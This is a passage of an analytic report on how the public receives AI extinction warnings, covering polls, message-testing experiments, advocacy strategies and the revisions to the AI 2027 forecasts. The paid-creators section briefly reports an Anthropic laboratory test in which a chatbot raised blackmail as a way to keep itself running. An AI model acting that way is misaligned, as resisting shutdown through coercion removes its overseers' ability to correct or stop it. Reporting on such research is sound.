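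If the rumour is true, the September posts would be an unlikely sales pitch, since they appeared just when the investors were asking for calm. That would count against only part of the marketing theory, because the article also argues that fear had been excellent marketing in earlier years. Talk of danger may impress an investor who wants to own the next great technology but put off a hospital that wants reliable software.

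There is somewhat better evidence that the September warnings were bad for business. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reports that Hubinger's post could complicate the share sale. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late November Anthropic was a public company worth $1 trillion. That is half the figure Axios had mentioned, but Axios was describing an upper limit, and share prices depend on many other things.

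The marketing theory can also become impossible to refute if its proponents treat a company's warnings as advertising and then, when the company stops warning, say it is improving its image for investors. A stricter version would predict that companies issue more warnings before they raise money, and that executives sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon reported that executives sound more frightened in private, though for now the public evidence for this is mostly his own account.

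## What surveys and message tests show about AI extinction warnings

Critics of AI companies often call extinction warnings a sales pitch. Public First asked 2,064 American adults about this in a survey for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

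No pollster seems to have asked Americans whether people exaggerate the dangers of AI, as Gallup has asked about global warming since 1997. The marketing question is a poor substitute because it concerns sincerity. A person could think that AI leaders are sincere but exaggerate, or that they are selling something and happen to be right. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22 percent of respondents in the same poll saw very little or no risk of AI destroying humanity, and they presumably think the warnings are exaggerated.

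The timing may have helped the leaders. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just called on the top American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had endorsed the idea. Executives probably look more sincere than usual when they ask for limits on their own business.

### Believing the warning and distrusting the industry

People can believe a warning is sincere without trusting the person who gives it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none.

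At least 47 percent of Americans must be both concerned about human survival and distrustful, since 73 percent were concerned and only 26 percent did not express distrust. The share could be as high as 73 percent.

This combination is reasonable. People who believe executives' warnings that their product might kill everyone have a good reason not to trust them with it. Others may have ignored the executives and formed their view of the danger from independent scientists or from using AI themselves. The poll can't distinguish between these groups. The question was also about trust in general, so someone might trust the leaders to describe the danger honestly but not to put safety before profit.

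Distrust of the industry was common well before September 2026. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 42 percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33 percent thought they did. By March 2026 only 26 percent of American voters viewed AI positively, according to an NBC News poll reported in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). So the September warnings can't have created all of the distrust, and we can't tell whether they added to it without an earlier answer to the same question.

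When Quinnipiac repeated one of its March questions in September, 53 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. So the most widely seen extinction warning so far seems to have hardly changed what people expect from AI day to day, though few were probably thinking about extinction when they answered.

AI companies might not gain much trust by sounding calmer. Blue Rose Research (2026) reports that American voters are suspicious of leaders who say everything is OK. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that critics also distrust warnings from companies that keep building AI. People who distrust both warnings and reassurances are probably judging the speaker more than the message.

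### Why the polls do not form one trend

Headline figures from polls about AI and extinction cannot be compared directly because the questions differ so much. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults in April 2023 about their concern "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and YouGov (2023) asked another 1,989 the same question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the result of a very similar question from late 2024. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* describes a Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025. Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* presents The Argument magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters.

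| Date | Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| November 2023 | YouGov | Same | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | Survey reported by MarketingProfs | Nearly the same | 36% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
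| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| September 2026 | Politico | How big the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The polls asked different questions, so these figures are not good evidence that fear of extinction halved in the eight months to June 2026 and then more than doubled by September. Someone who thought throughout 2026 that the chance of extinction was 10 percent would probably have told The Argument in June that extinction was not likely. In September, the same person could have told Politico that the risk was moderate and Quinnipiac that they were very concerned.

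The result also depends on which answers people add together. Politico's 63 percent consists of 17 percent who thought AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity, 20 percent who called the risk significant and 26 percent who called it moderate. Leaving out the last group gives 37 percent, which is much closer to The Argument's 27 percent. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Landymore's headline about terrified Americans both present an estimate of risk as fear, but people can consider an activity moderately risky without being afraid of it, as many do with driving.

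Several polls also ask about dangers other than extinction by a rogue machine:

- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which could mean anything from emptying bank accounts to killing everyone. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. Some of those concerned about human survival may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or governments.
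- The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, reports that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity, but only if companies develop it without proper safeguards.

High figures may partly reflect a willingness to call almost any disaster likely. In an older YouGov poll, 44 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25 percent thought the same of an alien invasion. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61 percent thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too intelligent for humans to control, so at least 24 percent must have called both likely. This suggests that calling an outcome "somewhat likely" is a weak sign of belief, since someone who is unsure might say it of two incompatible futures.

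Merely mentioning AI in a survey question may raise concern. When Blue Rose Research asked about the risk that you or someone in your family will lose a job in the next year, 52 percent were concerned. When the question specified losing a job because of AI, 56 percent were concerned, even though that is only one way to lose a job. The gap is small and could be due to chance.

Repeating the same question is a better way to measure change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about this rose among liberals from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent.

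The gap between the parties on AI risk is still much smaller than the one Gallup found on climate change. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk from AI, compared with 60 percent of Donald Trump's. But a week later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. If opinion continues to divide, people may start to judge an extinction warning by which party it seems to come from, which would make it harder for the warning to reach the whole country.

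### The gap between concern and priority

The Argument also asked voters to name their two most important issues. Only 6 percent chose AI, although 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. 25 percent of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

Jain's article does not mention it, but these figures imply that voters who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to make it a priority. If 27 percent of voters expected extinction and 25 percent expected it but left AI out of their top two, only about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and chose AI. That is roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction. The other 4 percent of voters who chose AI were about 5 percent of the remaining 73 percent. The published figures are rounded, so the real difference could be somewhat larger, or there could be none.

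Jain's headline claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A voter who can name only two issues may leave out AI because paying the rent is more urgent. Others may care a great deal but think no government can do anything about it, like the Britons in Capstick and Pidgeon's study who doubted that action on climate change would help. Many may also not really believe what they told the pollster.

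Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that public opinion can then change quickly. They point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. This may be a good guide to how people will react to losing jobs, but people can't learn about extinction by living through it.

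Other surveys show the same gap. In Trippenbach and colleagues' five-country survey, people considered unemployment, war, mental health and climate change more important problems than AI. An audience can therefore accept a warning without treating it as urgent, and campaigners who look only at the figures for concern will overestimate their support.

### Why people rejected the 2023 extinction statement

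In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement signed by many leading AI researchers and executives. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities (2023) polled American adults about the statement on 2–3 June and found that 59 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed. Those who disagreed most often cited competing priorities.

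For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. This time 31.2 percent disagreed. The researchers sorted their comments by theme, and a comment could fit more than one:

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
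| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Some people who disagreed with the statement were still concerned about AI. One thought it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and another said that AI was an issue but not one that would cause extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that comparing AI with other major threats might provoke a backlash, but notes that its data do not show that this happened. Without the comparison, some of these people might have agreed, but others might have thought the statement was about something minor.

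Throughout the comments, respondents expressed perceived alarmism in words such as "overblown", "overdramatic" and "massively exaggerated". The researchers did not count it separately, so we can't tell how common it was. One respondent recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". This person had apparently lost faith in extinction warnings after their prediction failed.

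None of the themes concerns the signatories' motives, even though several signatories ran AI companies. Respondents were judging a single sentence, which may have given them little reason to think about who wrote it. The suspicion that extinction talk is marketing could also have spread later. Either way, the main obstacle in 2023 seems to have been that people had other things to worry about. Climate Outreach found something similar when it asked Britons why they weren't more worried about climate change.

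### Experiments with extinction warnings

If people can only worry about so much, extinction warnings might distract them from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

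Participants read five headlines with short introductions, about either the existential risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not tone. A control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much impact they would have.

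The table shows how the existential headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. Study 3 reused measures from the first two experiments.

| Rating | First measured | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |
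| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |

The last three rows contain only one negative number, though most should be negative if extinction warnings were a distraction. That number, the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, disappeared in the larger Study 3. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect. After they adjusted for this, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Both increases in the first row remained significant, although a ten-point version of the same question gave weaker results.

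On average, the headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, so they did not backfire. Participants still rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms, and thought AI less capable of causing them. The study measured only immediate reactions to a few headlines.

But Kayser-Bril's charge of distraction is about politicians rather than newspaper readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of distraction in individuals. It leaves open whether extinction talk changes what regulators look at or which research is funded. Legislative sessions are short, so legislators could worry about every kind of harm and still have time to pass a law about only one.

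A much longer warning also increased belief in the danger. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. They asked how likely it was that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severely disempower humanity. Among attendees who had known little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate after the event was 70 percent.

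People who choose to attend such an event are unusual, and there was no comparison group. Some newcomers may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. Still, if apocalyptic titles reliably put people off, at least a few newcomers should have left less worried than they arrived.

Neither study measured trust in the speaker. Kestin and Soares asked about probability, confidence and priority. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across their experiments, including conspiracy beliefs and support for a petition. No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have tested whether warning that AI could cause extinction makes a person less credible.

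The literature on trust in AI can make this gap hard to see, because people can trust or distrust an AI system itself. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), for instance, tested ways of telling people about the risks of using chatbots for health information. The warnings lowered trust in the chatbots themselves, which is presumably the aim of such warnings. They made no significant difference to how confident people felt about deciding when to rely on a chatbot.

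The best evidence so far comes from climate change, where van Eck and van der Meer found that a frightened scientist was about as credible as a neutral one. An AI researcher who works for the company causing the danger could easily seem less credible. Researchers could test this by attributing the same extinction warning to a professor, a current employee or a former employee, giving other participants a milder version, and asking everyone about the speaker's expertise and honesty.

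### Ranking messages against each other

Campaigners have been more interested in which warnings persuade people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

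The survey used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Forcing people to choose avoids a common problem with rating scales, where people give high marks to nearly everything.

In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people pick it as most compelling, minus the number of times they pick it as least compelling, divided by the number of times it appears. In this test, each message would have appeared about 3,500 times. If people picked one as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 500 times, its score would be 700 ÷ 3,500, or 0.2. A score of zero means people picked the message as most compelling and least compelling equally often.

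Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues say in their summary that existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it was last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

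The ranking can't show whether extinction messages work. Each question has one winning message and one losing message, so some must score below zero even if all 18 are excellent. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 30 percent of people to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 28 percent. If most people found the jobs message slightly more compelling, the extinction message could finish far behind in the ranking despite being almost as useful. It would also finish last if it persuaded nobody or put people off signing. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that a movement built around catastrophic risk could be "counterproductive", but their test did not measure whether messages backfire or how much people trust whoever delivers them.

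The test also didn't measure whether people would act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore produce fewer letters to Congress than its score suggests.

Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could pull down the average. Mental health did poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme would have scored about zero. Better-written extinction messages might also have scored higher, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its presentation.

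They offer three explanations for the low score: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They admit they have no direct evidence that these processes affect responses to AI. The first explanation also fits the results poorly. Weapons of mass destruction are an obvious reminder of death, yet messages about them scored higher than messages about existential risk. Messages about children scored higher still, and people in the focus groups repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The third explanation is more convincing, since most people can picture losing a job or worrying about a child.

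The researchers are not neutral. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious wish to see it come last. But the result supports their argument that campaigns should start with everyday harms, and an independent team might have written different messages.

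The test also took place almost eleven months before Coxon's resignation. Trippenbach and colleagues noted at the time that Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low despite years of warnings, while stories about suicide had attracted far more interest. Since then, tens of millions of people may have seen AI researchers say that their own work could kill everyone, which might make extinction feel less abstract. Testing the same 18 messages again would show whether extinction now ranks higher, but a ranking wouldn't show whether people find every theme more compelling than they did in 2025.

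## How AI risk advocates choose what to say

Trippenbach and colleagues concluded from their message test that campaigners should lead with jobs and children. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks campaigners already say far too little about extinction. Their intended audiences partly differ, since Soares writes mostly about talking to politicians, while Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise voters.

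### Stating the extinction claim plainly

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) argues that people who believe AI could kill everyone should say so loudly and often, perhaps especially if they work in policy. Soares reasons that a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief encourages listeners to treat it as shameful. He describes a dinner with an elected official where the boldest thing the other guests would say was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official was more worried that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

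Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his description, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One of the drafters thought a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares instead noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance objected that AI regulation would help China or protect big companies from competition. He concluded that they thought they were being asked to regulate an ordinary industry. He also thinks the bill's mildness looked "fishy", because people who expect everyone to die do not normally ask for annual reports.

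Soares admits that he and the drafter each saw the same events as support for what they already believed. He offers the responses to his book as better evidence. He and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. However, most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. The endorsements show that a blunt message can impress some serious people, but nobody sent a softer book to a comparable group to compare the responses.

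Others have taken the same approach. When the research centre Imagining the Digital Future (2026) asked how society could become more resilient in the age of AI, one respondent complained that the questions seemed "premised on the continued existence of humans".

One objection is that a plain statement may claim too much. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this objection in its title. If those questions are unsettled, "everyone dies" goes beyond the evidence, even if the danger is serious. The book's title does have one advantage over most apocalyptic forecasts, because it states a condition and no date, so a decade without superintelligence would not refute it.

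One commenter on Soares's essay warned that people have learned to dismiss anyone who says that a danger is unlikely but too terrible to ignore. Philosophers call an extreme version of this argument Pascal's mugging. Soares agreed that the argument does damage, and blamed campaigners who think the danger is large but describe it as small because that sounds more reasonable. He would rather they said, "I'm not talking about a tiny risk." He also claimed that hardly anyone who had studied the issue thought the chance was small, but other commenters reminded him of an informed sceptic who put it at around 1 percent.

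Another commenter finds it annoying when people treat a contested claim as obvious, because listeners who disagree will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid. Soares replied that he wasn't asking anyone to pretend. He said that by courage he means naming the problem, and he granted that arrogance can cause a backlash. A third commenter noticed that Soares's examples of good sentences mostly begin with "I", as in "I don't think humanity should be doing it", whereas his bad examples include "we can all agree". Reactance theory predicts that people resist a message when they feel pressured. If so, a speaker may provoke less resistance by stating a frightening belief as their own than by stating a mild belief on everyone's behalf.

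### Leading with jobs and children

The case for leading with everyday harms rests on the message test and on an argument about lobbying. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public gives an issue low priority, lobbyists and officials decide it among themselves, and technology companies have far more lobbyists than their critics do. Campaigners therefore need voters to care enough to create "policy demand". Extinction warnings had not created that demand by late 2025. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous warnings and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported that teenagers had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

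Trippenbach and colleagues also found that poorer people worry more about AI than richer people do. The researchers suggest that many people see AI as part of an economic system that already treats them badly. Advocates who campaign about jobs can draw on that grievance, so they don't have to explain a new danger from scratch as they would with superintelligence.

They discuss one awkward counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and influenced public opinion and policy. They reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that apocalyptic messages can succeed once people have something to compare the danger with. AI agents that break into computer systems might eventually provide that comparison.

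The weakest step in their argument is the claim that public demand for regulation would lower the risk of extinction. Voters angry about jobs may demand retraining or unemployment benefits, and parents may demand age limits for chatbots. A government could provide all of these without slowing the development of superintelligence. Some measures, such as letting outsiders test models before release, would help with both kinds of danger, but campaigners would have to ask for them specifically.

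Soares instead complains that leading with lesser harms hides what the speaker really fears. In one of his examples of what not to do, a person who worries mainly about superintelligence tells a politician that it would be terrible if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons. The statement is true, but it misleads the politician about what the speaker thinks. If the politician later finds out, they will doubt the speaker's honesty.

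This charge does not apply to everyone who talks about jobs. Janet Oganah, who makes TikTok videos about AI and work, hides nothing if work is her concern. The Seismic Foundation has published its reasons for leading with everyday harms. A campaigner could avoid the problem by telling an audience, "I'm most worried about extinction, but you don't have to share that worry to support this law." Soares himself recommends cooperating where interests overlap, as long as the speaker has been open about the disagreement.

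Some people who care about present harms would also object to the alliance. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Someone with this view could feel used by a campaign that takes up their cause to get people interested in superintelligence.

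Warnings about jobs can also be publicly proven wrong, and sooner than warnings about extinction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, used this error as an argument against AI "doomerism". The argument is weak because a mistake about hospitals is little evidence of whether a superintelligent system would obey people. But it may convince readers who remember only that Hinton made a dramatic prediction that was wrong.

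*OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman predicted AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. It also describes a study of 6,000 executives, most of whom had seen little impact from AI on their operations. A campaign that repeats forecasts like Suleyman's could lose credibility by the end of 2027 if those forecasts prove wrong.

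### Paying creators

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how ControlAI, a British non-profit, reached an audience by paying people who already had one. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 received just over 8,000 views in total. A single paid collaboration received 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode that ControlAI sponsored on the popular science channel SciShow received 1.8 million.

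Other groups are training creators or funding their work. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supports experienced video makers for eight weeks and requires that 60 percent of what they post in that time be about AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. This is a change for a movement whose donors had spent most of the past decade, and hundreds of millions of dollars, trying to persuade elite institutions.

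Familiar creators may be more credible than campaigners because their viewers already trust them. They can also explain the subject in ordinary words. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who advises creators, told the fellows that terms such as "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to most people. When he tells strangers in bars and airports that he thinks "we might all die", they usually want to hear more. But people who chat with a stranger about AI are more receptive than most, and few would tell him if they thought he sounded like a crank.

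Viewers have reason to suspect that a paid creator is saying what the sponsor wants. Critics of the movement already use its funding against it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, although he has launched his own political fund. A creator can reduce the suspicion by disclosing the payment and staying free to disagree. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". That makes it hard to accuse him of reading out ControlAI's opinions, but it also means that ControlAI paid to reach an audience whose host doubts its central claim.

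The bigger danger to credibility may come from the competition for clicks. Drew Spartz, who runs an AI safety channel, made a video about Anthropic research in which a chatbot raised the possibility of using blackmail to keep itself running. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views. The new title had a basis in the research, but it turned a minor detail into the main point. Some viewers may have felt manipulated when they learned that the video was about an artificial laboratory test, and view counts don't measure how many did.

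### *AI 2027* and its revisions

A date makes a warning easier to picture and remember, but it also lets critics declare that the warning has failed once the date passes. The best-known dated forecast about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might progress from 2025 to superintelligence in 2027. In the darker of its two endings, AI destroys humanity.

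Readers naturally took the title "AI 2027" as a prediction that the events it describes would happen in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 only the most likely single year, and they thought a later date more likely than not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 10 percent each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that 2027 is wrong, and the total probability passes 50 percent only in 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining this in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

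In January 2026, newspapers reported that AI forecasters had retreated, comparing the year the forecasters had once considered most likely with a newer, later forecast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the team had never been confident about 2027 and listed its past forecasts. The newspapers exaggerated the change, but Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had moved their dates back by several years.

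The team has since moved them forward again. The table gives forecasts for AGI, here meaning AI that beats top experts at virtually every task, and for two earlier milestones. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50 percent chance of happening.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo's median is 2028, Lifland's is 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | Kokotajlo's median is December 2030, Lifland's is January 2035 |
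| April 2026 | AI worth more to a company than all its programmers | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that outperforms the best human research team | Kokotajlo gives even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Same | All the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027 |

The April change comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. Then METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of help from AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and now give a 35 to 65 percent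 chance of AGI before 2028.

A good forecaster should revise a forecast when the evidence changes, even though repeated revisions can look like indecision. But if someone always moves the date later, as happened with many of the expired climate forecasts, the audience can predict the next delay and should discount the current date. Kokotajlo, by contrast, has moved his date both earlier and later.

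The November update raises doubts about the team's calibration and its presentation. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance to AI speeding up progress this much by November. The team was too cautious this time, but a surprise that large suggests the model's forecasts were overconfident. The update's full title also says that it "looks like" the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all", which is more definite than the underlying probabilities. If it doesn't happen that year, critics will probably quote the title.

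The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but Lifland and colleagues call for a slowdown. A successful pause would make the forecast look wrong, just as computer repairs made predictions about the millennium bug look wrong. Lifland and colleagues have partly protected themselves by stating the assumption in advance.

### How accurate AI forecasts have been

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the pace their AI 2027 scenario described, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. The scenario predicted that the best score on a programming test in mid-2025 would be 85 percent, but it was 74.5 percent. It also slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that a graph they had published contained an error. They have an obvious interest in how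 their own forecasts are graded, but they published their predictions and results for others to check.

Most other forecasters made larger errors in the opposite direction, underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, and the public underestimated AI the most. AI researchers came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey, their median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Company leaders slightly overestimated progress. Todd, who writes about AI and expected fast progress, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on a hard mathematics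 test by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

These results make it harder to dismiss AI warnings by saying that people always exaggerate the technology. But AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, seems to point the other way. By August 2026 it had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as misses, including Hinton's about radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

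The two records are compatible. The website covers "the loudest public predictions", which tend to come from famous people who expect a great deal very soon, whereas Todd included ordinary researchers and the public. The website also records only hits and misses, so a prediction that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never comes true. Five predictions are too few to judge anyone by. Still, the public hears the loudest predictions most often, so people could reasonably get the impression that AI forecasts fail, even though most forecasters underestimated AI progress.

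Todd notes that he and most forecasters were right not to expect AI to greatly affect employment or economic growth yet. AI can therefore become much more capable than almost anyone predicted without changing daily life as much as the warnings suggested.

### A record on catastrophe

Someone who has predicted AI's progress well has earned some trust about how capable it will be next year, but nobody can yet have a record of predicting whether a very capable AI would kill people.

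Multiplying two probabilities shows how much a good record on capabilities should count. Suppose one listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance of superhuman AI by 2030 and a 10 percent chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it arrived, which makes the combined chance 3 percent. If reading Todd raises the first figure to 90 percent, the combined chance rises to 9 percent. A second listener also starts at 30 percent but puts the chance of catastrophe from superhuman AI at 0.1 percent, so the same news raises the combined chance from 0.03 to 0.09 percent. Both should triple their estimates, but Todd's scores do not help settle their disagreement about how dangerous superhuman AI would be.

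Experts disagree widely about p(doom), the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99 percent and Anthropic's Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 percent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who says 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone giving such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Admitting this makes his estimate somewhat less authoritative, but it also makes it harder to accuse him later of false precision.

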